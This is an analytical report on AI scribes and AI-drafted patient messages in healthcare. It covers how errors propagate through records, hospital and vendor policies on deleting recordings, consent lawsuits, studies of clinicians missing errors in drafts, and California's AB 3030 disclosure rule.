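Once a doctor signs a note, other people and programs use it. Sorin and Klang list later notes, referrals, orders, billing codes, disease registries and AI summaries among the places an error can reach. A wrong dose may go into the next medication list. If the scribe leaves out the patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that anyone discussed it. Copying and pasting already spreads errors through electronic records this way, and AI scribes are another source of errors.

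In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how readily an AI system repeats an error from an earlier note. They took records of 300 real hospital stays and chose diagnoses that did not appear in them. A language model rephrased a passage from each record, then wrote a second version that also mentioned the new diagnosis as a possibility. The two versions of the record were otherwise identical. Another model summarised the hospital stay from each version, as it might for a discharge summary.

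When the planted diagnosis was one that often accompanies the patient's main condition, the model repeated it in 24.6% of cases. It repeated unlikely diagnoses in 16.1% of cases, though the difference could be due to chance. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. When the models repeated a diagnosis, they nearly always kept it as a possibility rather than a confirmed diagnosis. Standard measures of summary quality didn't detect the problem, so a hospital relying on them would have missed it.

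A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that only 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported by the record. The model had repeated seven of those 14, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

The records predated AI scribes, the errors were artificial, and the researchers used models they could run on their own computers, not the strongest available. The experiment also covered only one step, from a note to a summary, and no doctor reviewed either. In a hospital, a doctor would normally sign the summary too and might remove the diagnosis.

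But that doctor would be checking against a source that already contains the error. A doctor who wonders why the summary mentions a possible blood clot, for example, will find it in the chart, in an earlier note signed by a colleague. An AI judge comparing the summary with the chart would also pass it, because the summary is faithful to the record. To discover that nobody ever suspected a clot, the doctor would have to ask the colleague or go back to what was said at the original visit.

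## Deleting the recording after the note is signed

A doctor who doubts an old note can rarely check it against what was said at the visit, because hospitals and vendors commonly delete an AI scribe's recording within weeks. Some delete it as soon as the doctor finalises the note. The debate over deletion is mostly about privacy and lawsuits, but the recording is also the best source for checking what the doctor signed.

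### How long vendors and hospitals keep recordings

The evidence on how commonly institutions delete these records is informal. Goodman and Morgan wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine in December 2025 that most US institutions, and perhaps all, delete transcripts once the note is final, and that many never receive the audio. They relied on conversations with colleagues and discussions in research and legal networks because hospitals hadn't made their policies public, according to *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a summary of the article by the patient group IPCSG.

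Vendors are more open. The table uses Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot*, Commure's *Data retention policy*, Heidi's *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?* and a help page from EverHealth. The periods for the two health systems come from The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) and Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, a reprint of a New York Times article.

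| Scribe or health system | Stated retention |
|---|---|
| EverHealth Scribe | Audio until the clinician finalises the note |
| Kaiser Permanente, which uses Abridge | Recordings for no more than 14 days |
| UCLA Health | Audio and transcript for 14 days |
| Heidi | Transcripts and notes for 1 to 90 days, as the customer chooses |
| Microsoft Dragon Copilot | Audio and transcript for up to 90 days |
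| Commure Scribe | Audio, transcripts and generated text for six years |

A vendor can keep a recording for a long time without letting the doctor use it. Microsoft keeps audio, transcripts and drafts for up to 90 days, but users can't play the audio back, according to its *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs*. When a Commure customer deletes a visit, it is removed only from their own account, and the company keeps an encrypted copy for legal and audit purposes. A doctor could therefore be unable to check a recording that a court could still order the vendor to produce.

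It is harder to find out what happens to the first draft and the doctor's edits. Majid Afshar, a physician at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told the Times that only the draft note stays in the patient's record, with any edits the doctor made. It is unclear from this whether anyone can later tell the software's words from the doctor's. Microsoft's general FAQ gives no retention period for a log of edits. The UC Davis researchers could get editing figures for only a fraction of their notes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises buyers to ask how long the supplier keeps each type of data, including the user's interactions with the software.

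### What official and professional bodies advise

NHS England permits early deletion but does not require it. Under its guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, an organisation "could" delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary as accurate and adequate, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026) reported this advice in March.

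The doctor's signature triggers the deletion, so if the doctor signs without reading, the clinic can delete the evidence just as an unchecked note enters the record. NHS England also wants ongoing audits of clinical documentation, and auditors can't look for omissions without a source, so a hospital that takes the audits seriously will need to use the exception. It will also have to change NHS England's suggested script, in which doctors promise patients that the recording will be deleted once the doctor has checked the notes.

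In the US, the American Medical Association (AMA) and state medical and hospital associations argue that recordings and transcripts are only temporary aids to writing the note, and that the law shields them from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. In 2026, a Washington state trial judge ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* on the related question of whether patients have a right to exam-room audio. According to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, the judge held that they don't and treated the audio as administrative material, much like a doctor's handwritten notes. The AMA had filed arguments in the case. A trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

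Patients in England have a right under data protection law to copies of recordings and transcripts, but they have to ask while the clinic still has them.

### What each deletion removes

If a clinic deletes the audio and keeps the transcript, nobody can tell what the speech recognition got wrong. Suppose the patient said ibuprofen and the software transcribed it as nifedipine. The note would match the transcript, so a reviewer comparing them would find nothing to correct. The software can also transcribe every word correctly but attribute some of them to the wrong person. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* warns that a clinician's question can end up in the note as something the patient reported.

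Once both the recording and the transcript are gone, omissions are almost impossible to find. A note that leaves out the patient's breathlessness looks the same as a note about a patient who had none. A reader can still catch additions that conflict with other facts, such as a physical examination recorded for a telephone call. Losing the transcript matters much less if the audio survives, because the clinic can transcribe it again.

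With only the recording and the signed note, an auditor can count the errors that reached the record, but can't tell whether the software or the doctor made them, or how many other errors the doctor fixed. Measuring the share of draft errors that doctors catch also requires the first draft. Zhou and colleagues had all three for dictated notes.

### The case for deletion

Many patients would rather not be recorded. Adriana Webb, a social worker at a Kaiser hospital in Los Angeles, told The Markup that some patients don't even want diagnoses such as HIV in their chart. A recording contains far more than a chart, including asides a doctor would never write down. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that patients also talk about relatives and friends, who haven't consented.

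Privacy lawyers start from data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold no more personal information than it needs. *The rise of AI scribes*, by the Canadian law firm Aird & Berlis, suggests that clinics consider whether they need to retain everything a scribe creates. Minimisation also limits the damage from a breach. A health system that records a million visits a year holds about 38,000 recordings at any time if it deletes them after 14 days, and six million if it keeps them for six years.

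People may also speak less freely when they know a recording is being kept. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient who wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing new symptoms, and who declines to be recorded. The doctor replies that they rely on the technology and asks whether the patient has a specific concern. The patient gives in and never mentions the drugs. Prompt deletion could help a patient like this, but only if they knew about it beforehand and believed it would happen. Many patients probably don't know about it. *Off the Record*, a report by the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch, found that fewer than 7% of medical providers using AI scribes mentioned them in their privacy policies.

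Goodman and Morgan think hospitals' main motive for deleting recordings is fear of malpractice suits. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* identifies the specific danger as a transcript that differs from the final note and that a court can obtain. Fox and colleagues found that such differences are common even in notes that clinicians write themselves. A patient's lawyer with a transcript could probably embarrass almost any doctor, including one whose mistakes had nothing to do with the patient's injury.

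### The case for keeping the source

Patients often find mistakes in their notes, and in England they can ask for a correction. NHS England considers this right upheld if the clinic corrects the note and deletes the recording that led to the mistake. That works well if someone notices the mistake before the recording is deleted. A patient who first reads the note a month later can still dispute it, but the only evidence left may be the patient's memory and the doctor's signed note.

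In Goodman and Morgan's example, a patient describes back pain that feels like fire, hurts to touch and doesn't get worse with movement. The draft reduces this to "musculoskeletal back pain" and recommends physical therapy. The patient's own words could suggest shingles without a rash, but a later doctor who has only the note has no reason to think of it. With the transcript, that doctor could reconsider the diagnosis if the therapy failed.

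Researchers also want transcripts so that they can measure how often scribes make errors and how often clinicians catch them. Goodman and Morgan object that AI companies may keep deidentified recordings and transcripts to develop new products while hospitals destroy their own copies. The hospital then has less material for checking the software than the company that sells it has.

Some doctors see the recording as protection. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues argue in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (2026) that a transcript could help a clinician in court by showing what was said and recommended, though not in every dispute and only if it is accurate. Their larger aim is to audit doctors' reasoning against clinical guidelines, which many doctors would like much less than legal protection. Misrai and colleagues accept that doctors might start tailoring what they say to the auditor.

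Fairness is another argument for keeping the recording, regardless of who would win in court. Without it, a court has the note and two people's memories, and the doctor may remember the visit mainly from a note that software wrote. Goodman and Morgan add that patients increasingly make their own recordings, so a hospital that deletes its copy could leave the patient with the only one. It isn't clear whether transcripts would help patients or doctors more often. In September 2026, Healthcare Dive reported that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes.

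### When a lawsuit is foreseeable

A hospital can generally delete recordings on a fixed schedule, but in the US it must stop once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit in which they would matter. In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have preserved electronic evidence, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to make up for the harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence before telling jurors to presume that the recording was unfavourable to that party, or deciding the whole case against it. Most malpractice suits go through state courts, which have their own rules.

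In England, Practice Direction 31B requires lawyers to tell their clients to preserve relevant documents as soon as litigation is contemplated. This duty expressly covers electronic documents that would otherwise be deleted under a retention policy.

If a patient has a severe reaction to an antibiotic three days after a visit and insists that she told the doctor about her allergy, a hospital that deletes recordings after 14 days has 11 days left to recognise a possible claim and stop the deletion, quite possibly on a vendor's servers. If she first complains after six weeks, the recording is gone, but the hospital has probably broken no duty, provided it had no earlier warning. Few patients sue within weeks, so short schedules appeal to hospital lawyers. A court might be less sympathetic if the hospital's own emails showed that it chose the schedule to keep recordings away from juries.

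The software has to let staff pause deletion. NHS England tells organisations to halt deletion when a patient requests their data, and to choose a product that can keep records for longer when a patient has asked to restrict their use. The same function would let a hospital preserve a recording for a lawsuit. Staff also have to know when to use it, including receptionists, who may be the first to hear about a bad outcome.

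### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

Jose Saucedo had a routine physical at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in July 2025. He later read in his patient portal that he had been "advised" of the recording and had "consented". In his lawsuit, he alleges that nobody told him or asked for his agreement, according to Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*. Sharp, a large health system in San Diego, had started using Abridge that April, as de Marco reported in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (2025).

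Saucedo contacted Sharp, which confirmed that it had used the tool and apologised, according to Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent*. Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a vendor's guide to the case, adds that Sharp allegedly told him the audio would stay on Abridge's servers for about 30 days and that Sharp could not remove it sooner.

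He filed a proposed class action in San Diego Superior Court in late November 2025. California generally requires everyone in such a conversation to agree before anyone records it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that he wants damages, a correction to his medical records and a proper consent process. He also alleges that Abridge kept recordings to improve its AI. Sharp called patient safety and privacy its "top priorities" but declined to discuss pending litigation, according to a newspaper story on ArcaMax. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

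The consent statement is the part most relevant to sign-off. The complaint calls it boilerplate, so a template may have put the same sentence in every note. If Saucedo is right, a clinician signed a note containing a false statement about a visit they had been present for a short time earlier, and they should have noticed the error if they read the note carefully.

The missing first draft could help show whether the software, a template or the clinician supplied the sentence. The audio might reveal whether anyone asked for consent, if the clinician started recording before raising the subject. On a 30-day schedule, the audio would have been deleted by about the end of August, roughly three months before the lawsuit, unless Sharp or Abridge stopped the deletion. Saucedo had his own reasons for asking that the recording be deleted, but it may have been his best evidence.

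Other patients have since filed similar suits. In *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), three patients accuse the California health systems Sutter Health and MemorialCare of recording visits without meaningful consent. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, November 2026) describes a Pittsburgh lawsuit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin) covers a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital for allegedly letting Abridge take recordings offsite to improve its products. These cases give hospitals another reason to keep fewer recordings, though deleting a recording quickly doesn't excuse making it unlawfully.

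### Ways to keep some of the evidence

Some scribes, including Abridge, link passages of the draft to the parts of the transcript they came from, so a doctor who doubts a sentence can check it in seconds without searching the whole conversation. No published study seems to have measured whether these links help doctors catch more errors. They should help most with additions and wrong details, because an omission leaves no sentence to click on. Clinicians can miss omissions even with the full source in front of them, as they did in the test by Bedi and colleagues. The links also stop working when the clinic deletes the transcript, so people who read the note after that can't use them.

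Another option is to delete the audio after a short delay. Misrai and colleagues suggest keeping it until the clinician has validated the transcript, or for a brief fixed period in which auditors can take samples. The clinic would then keep a transcript under a pseudonym. They present this as a proposal to test and haven't shown that it improves safety. When the delay starts matters as much as how long it lasts, because a note can wait months for a signature, as one did in Zhou and colleagues' study. If the delay starts at the visit, a doctor who signs late may have no recording left to check the draft against, so it would be better to start it at the signature.

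Deidentifying the material would let a hospital keep it for longer, but Gerke and Simon warn that others can sometimes re-identify deidentified data, and that a hospital may need special software to disguise a patient's voice. Destroying the audio avoids that problem, but makes any mistakes in the transcript permanent if nobody has checked it first.

Sampled audits look like the best compromise. A hospital could keep the audio, transcript, draft and signed note from a random 1% of visits and delete the other recordings on schedule. If it recorded 10,000 visits a week, it would have 100 notes to audit. If eight signed notes had a serious error, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%. After a year of the same results, the hospital would know the rate to within about one percentage point. The AI review in the census by Fox and colleagues cost less than a dollar a note, although clinicians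 would still have to check its findings.

Misrai and colleagues would add reviews of high-risk cases, have a body outside line management run the audits, and keep the results out of disciplinary proceedings. Goodman and Morgan think US law may protect transcripts from discovery if a hospital uses them strictly for quality improvement. For broader research, they suggest new legislation, which could, for example, set a period during which lawyers can't obtain transcripts for malpractice cases.

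Patients would have to consent to the audit as well as to the note-taking. Gerke and Simon describe a chiropractor whose patients had signed forms allowing recordings for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretapping law. A hospital auditing its own notes is very different, but a consent form that covers only documentation may not be enough.

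The clinic could also give the patient a copy. EverHealth tells clinicians they can share the transcript with patients who ask for it. The patient can then dispute an error long after the clinic has deleted its copy, and can decide how private the conversation should stay. Some patients already record visits on their phones, but the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) reports that the apps for this often have only a few thousand downloads and that some hospitals might forbid them. Giving the patient a copy does not reduce a hospital's fear of lawsuits, and a hospital that has deleted its own recording cannot tell whether the patient's version is complete.

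## AI-drafted replies to patients' messages

A drafted reply to a patient should be easier to check than an AI scribe's note, because the patient's question is in writing and usually short. But the clinician also has to judge whether the advice is right, and can't do that just by comparing the draft with the question.

Hospitals want help with these replies because patients now send far more messages through portals, the secure websites or apps connected to their medical records. Across 2,067 US hospitals, the average patient wrote 0.99 messages in 2020 and 2.5 in 2025, according to AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery*, a summary of a national study. For a doctor with 1,500 such patients, that would be a rise from about six messages per working day to 15. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reported that office visits rose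 too, so messages don't seem to be replacing appointments. An editorial published with the study warned that unless health systems set aside time for answering messages, clinicians will answer after hours or leave some patients without a reply.

### From the patient's question to the sent reply

Most live trials of drafted replies have taken place in the inbox of Epic's record system, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. The software gives a language model the patient's message, selected details from the chart and the vendor's prepared instructions, and the model writes a draft. A 2023 version sorted each message into one of four types, such as a question about results or medication, and chose the instructions to match. It also gave the model the patient's age, allergies and last clinic note. It skipped messages with attachments, messages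 in other languages and messages written on the patient's behalf.

The clinician sees the draft below the patient's message and can start from it or from a blank page, as *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. The clinician signs off on the reply by pressing send.

The quality of a draft may depend on how much of the record the model can search. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) compared Epic's drafts with those of two in-house systems at the Mayo Clinic that could search the hospital's records and a separate radiotherapy database. They chose 51 messages that needed clinical judgement. Six clinicians who didn't know which system had written each draft rated the quality of Epic's drafts at 2.95 out of 5 on average, and the in-house drafts at 4.27 and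 4.39. They thought about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with about 70% of the others. The in-house systems also used different models and instructions, so access to the record may not explain the whole gap.

A draft that seems to need no editing can still be wrong. The six clinicians agreed only weakly about which drafts were correct, and Cao and colleagues warn that clinicians may still have to check the patient details and recommendations in a draft that reads well. They didn't measure how long this checking takes.

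### Four faulty drafts among 18

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a simulation of this check, in which they asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit AI drafts for 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them: a misspelt drug name, out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply about a stomach bug to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

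Each of the four errors was left uncorrected by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one physician dealt with all four. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Clinicians checking AI-written summaries and dictated notes missed fewer errors, roughly half, although the errors were of different kinds.

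Seven to nine of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed the error, at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that judged review by counting edits would have recorded those four as careful reviewers.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, better software could make the remaining errors harder to catch, because a clinician who has just read 50 good drafts has less reason to expect a bad one.

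The test was small, and four errors can't represent everything that goes wrong in a draft. The patients were also fictitious. A physician who knew the child might have thought of diabetes sooner, and one worried about a real patient might have read more slowly. On the other hand, a real inbox has more than 18 messages, and the physician usually has other work waiting.

### How a draft changes the doctor's answer

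A draft can influence a doctor even if it contains no outright mistake. Early evidence comes from a simulation by Harvard-affiliated researchers, who used 100 invented cancer patients and GPT-4, now several generations old. Six oncologists first answered some of the patients' questions unaided. They then answered others by editing drafts whose source, human or AI, they were not told.

Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports that 58% of the drafts were usable without edits and 7.7% would have been unsafe if sent unchanged. Most of the unsafe drafts had the medical facts right but misjudged how urgent the situation was, as did two drafts in Biro's simulation.

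According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-4's drafts contained more explanation and fewer direct instructions than the replies the oncologists wrote alone. When the oncologists had a draft in front of them, their replies resembled it in content and became more like one another's. The researchers took this as early evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where the researchers worked, called for a "doctor in the loop" when it announced the results. Anchoring makes that safeguard weaker than it sounds. A doctor who forms an opinion from the patient's message before reading the draft gives a second opinion, but if the doctor reads the draft first, the reply may be mostly the software's opinion with the doctor's corrections.

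In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes starting from an AI draft. They edited only 34 of the 144 drafts. One surgeon normally tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". Another worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

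Other surgeons, who rated the answers without knowing how they had been produced, found the edited drafts more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than the answers written from scratch. The answers written from scratch averaged only 90 characters, so the edited drafts could easily be more complete. The surgeons who edited the drafts also corrected some bad errors, including a draft that assured patients no needle would go into the eye.

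### How often clinicians use the drafts

Clinicians don't use most drafts. Hu and colleagues list three live trials in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the 17.5% trial, use reached 35.8% at a follow-up that also included nurses. In another of the trials, nurses were more likely than doctors to recommend the tool.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a similar result at a large New York health system, where 75 staff used 19.4% of drafts over almost a year. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its instructions to the model. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. The software also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so staff had extra text to look at that they couldn't use.

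A draft can count as used even when the clinician keeps very little of its text. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a Dutch trial in which clinicians started from the draft for 58% of 919 replies. Only 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of the total, kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. In one example, the draft told a patient recovering from norovirus to wait three weeks before sending in a stool sample. The clinician changed this to four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high.

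These figures are more reassuring than Biro's simulation in one respect. Clinicians in a real clinic can discard a poor draft and write their own reply, and most do. The scoping review also found that clinicians in live pilots almost always needed to edit the drafts. But this protection depends on the drafts being visibly poor. If a hospital installs a system like Mayo's in-house ones, whose drafts mostly looked ready to send, clinicians will probably discard far fewer of them.

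### Errors in the drafts that clinicians choose

Clinicians seem to choose the better drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues at Stanford used an AI checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafts from the university's health system. The checker compared each draft with the patient's message, information from the chart and up to five similar messages that clinicians had answered before, then classified any errors using a list of 59 types.

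| | Drafts | Errors found | Errors per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician used the draft | 132 | 36 | 0.27 |
| Clinician discarded the draft | 1,438 | 989 | 0.69 |

The used drafts had 60% fewer errors on average than the unused ones. The largest differences were in obvious problems, such as an incomplete answer, the wrong patient's name or a cold tone. A few subtler errors were slightly more common in the used drafts, including failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, following the wrong clinical guideline and leaving out what to do if symptoms get worse.

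This fits the simulation, in which physicians missed urgent problems behind a plausible reply. It is weak evidence on its own, though. The largest of these increases was 1.1 percentage points, and with only 132 used drafts, one or two messages could account for it. The checker is also unreliable. When a physician reviewed 100 of the drafts, the physician found errors in 57 and the checker in 36, and their labels matched exactly in only half of the cases. (The researchers had deliberately included more flagged drafts in that sample, so 57% isn't an estimate for drafts in general.)

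The figures describe the drafts, not the replies that patients received, so clinicians may have corrected some of the 36 errors before sending. Chen and colleagues could have checked, because they extracted the patient's message, the draft and the sent reply for nearly 147,000 exchanges. Hospitals usually lack such a complete record for AI scribe notes. Nobody seems to have used such records yet to publish the share of draft errors that clinicians catch.

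### What the Dartmouth team measured

A July 2026 press release from Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, announced an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care staff. It warned that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues trained models on 144,000 conversations and drew their test messages from another 2,000. The main tests used only a few hundred messages. The hospital was not using AI to draft replies, so no doctor edited these drafts for a real patient. Instead, the researchers estimated how much editing each draft would have needed to match a clinician's reply.

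To do this, a second AI model went through the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looked for the same content in the draft. Anything missing from the draft counted as an addition the clinician would have to make, and anything extra counted as a deletion. Suppose the clinician's reply has four sentences and the draft has ten, two of which match. The draft covers 50% of what the clinician wanted to say (its recall), and 20% of the draft is wanted (its precision). The team combined the two with the harmonic mean:

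score = 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.29

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions about what good replies contain, scored 0.26. A small model that the team trained scored 0.25. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that such models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%. But both scores appear to come from 100 partly artificial messages, and the small models trained this way averaged only 0.14 on 300 real ones.

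The 26% is the reduction in editing compared with a draft of the same length that matched nothing in the final reply, not compared with writing the reply from scratch. In the example, the clinician would have to delete eight sentences and write two, for a total of ten changes. A draft that matched nothing would need 14, which gives the score of 0.29. Making those ten changes could easily be more work than writing the four-sentence reply from scratch. How much more depends on how quickly the clinician can delete text, since removing a paragraph takes a second but deciding whether to remove it takes longer.

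A low score doesn't mean the draft was bad, either. The researchers also tested one clinician's reply as the draft for another, and it scored just 0.24. Clinicians differ so much in what they tell patients that the best AI drafts came about as close to a given clinician's answer as a colleague's reply did.

### Drafts that answer when a doctor would ask

The differences between the drafts and the clinicians' replies are the more useful finding. Seegmiller and colleagues used another model to estimate how many replies contained each kind of content. The figures for the drafts are averages across three small models.

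| Content | Clinicians' replies | Drafts from untrained models | Drafts after the team's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 99% |

Without this training, the models gave explanations and recommendations in cases where a clinician would have asked for more information. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

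A separate review of primary care drafts, *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, found the same weakness. Of 139 drafts on general matters, 37% fell short in gathering information, often because they lacked a suitable follow-up question.

When a draft leaves out a question the patient should be asked, the person signing has to notice the omission, which is harder because the draft already offers an answer. A physician writing from scratch has to think about what could cause the nausea, while one given a sensible paragraph about diet may just check that the paragraph is sensible. The Dartmouth team's training considerably reduced these omissions, so they aren't inherent in AI drafting, and hospitals could test for them before buying a product.

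### Time spent editing

The Dartmouth researchers haven't yet measured how long editing takes. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, thinks a draft would save physicians much effort only if they had to edit less than 30% of it, and that they might lose time if they had to edit 75%. He also says colleagues save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

The Indian eye surgeons took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds when they had a draft. When they edited the draft, they took 50 seconds, so almost all the saving came from drafts they didn't edit, on which they must have spent about 21 seconds each. If this holds elsewhere, a hospital saves time mainly when its clinicians approve drafts unchanged, which is also how many of the errors in Biro's simulation got through.

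Live trials have found that AI drafts save clinicians little or no time. One trial in the review by Hu and colleagues found that physicians with drafts spent longer reading, spent no less time replying, and sent longer messages. Another found no change in reading or writing time, but clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, which may be worthwhile even without time savings. In the New York study, drafts reduced the time patients waited for an answer by 6.76%.

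*AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises a newer study in which replies took longer after clinicians got the tool, but were faster when clinicians used a draft. After-hours work didn't fall. The slower replies overall may be because clinicians use drafts for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway, while unused drafts add reading to the rest.

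*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) describes a study in which messages that involved interpreting clinical information took physicians the most time each. Scheduling corrections took more time overall because they were so frequent. A hospital could probably fix the scheduling errors by connecting the software to its appointment system, which would leave physicians more time for the clinical messages.

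### California's notice and its exemption

California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to say so and explain how to reach a human, unless a clinician has read the message. The notice must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and come at both the start and the end of an audio message. Messages about appointments and bills don't need one. State licensing authorities enforce the rule, including the medical boards for physicians.

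Under the exemption, a communication needs no notice if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" it. This wording is stricter than Medicare's regulation on signatures, whose main requirement doesn't mention reading or reviewing. But the law doesn't define a review, require a check against the chart, or require the reviewer to be the patient's own doctor. It also doesn't require clinics to keep proof that the review took place.

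There is a reasonable case for the exemption. If every message that AI helped write carried a notice, patients would soon ignore it, as clinicians probably ignore the speech recognition warnings in dictated notes. The exemption limits the notice to messages that no qualified person has checked, which gives clinics a reason to have someone check them. Patients can also fairly regard a message as their doctor's own if the doctor read it and chose to send it.

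Clinician sign-off works much less well as a guarantee that the message is right. In Biro's simulation, 19 of the 20 physicians sent at least one reply that contained an error. California would not have required a notice on any of those replies, as long as the physicians had read the drafts. The parent of the child with ketoacidosis would have received advice about a stomach virus that appeared to come from their doctor, without the instructions for reaching a human that an unreviewed message must include.

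The drafts that Stanford clinicians used had 27 errors per 100. If reviewers caught a third of them, roughly 18 errors would reach patients in every 100 replies, and if they caught half, 13 or 14 would. Many would be minor, such as a lack of empathy, and the two figures come from very different studies. In either case, the law would not require a notice on any of the 100 replies.

The state could strengthen the exemption without putting a notice on every message. It could require clinics to keep each draft with the reply, as Stanford's system evidently does, log how long the clinician had the draft open, and have someone audit a sample.

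### What patients want to know

Patients usually can't tell whether AI wrote a message. In one survey that Hu and colleagues reviewed, members of the public identified the author correctly about 65% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of disclosure. The researchers sent invented exchanges to members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system, and 1,455 people responded. The patients' questions concerned a prescription refill, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Some respondents saw a reply written by AI and others saw one written by a physician. The researchers also varied what they told respondents about the author, sometimes giving false information.

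People preferred the AI replies by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. Their satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when they were told that AI wrote the reply than when they were told a human did. Both effects were small. When told that AI had written the reply, 78% were satisfied, compared with 82% when told a human had and 81% when told nothing. The seriousness of the question did not clearly change how people reacted to the disclosure.

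Respondents reacted about the same when no author was disclosed as when a human author was disclosed, and Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human wrote the message unless told otherwise. So a patient who receives a message that is exempt under AB 3030 and has no notice will probably think the doctor wrote it.

The survey measured satisfaction with a message, and people can want information that makes them slightly less satisfied, so it doesn't show that patients would rather not know. The respondents were also volunteers, more educated than the committee members who didn't reply, and physicians had checked the AI replies for accuracy. Cavalier and colleagues still argue for disclosure, because they hold that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from. In interviews that epocrates summarised in 2026, people accepted AI that supports clinicians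 but wanted the clinician to remain the main provider of care.

Disclosures are hard to word accurately. When Cavalier and colleagues asked respondents to rank five of them, the most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". If Dr. T. sent the AI's draft unedited, that wording overstates the doctor's role.

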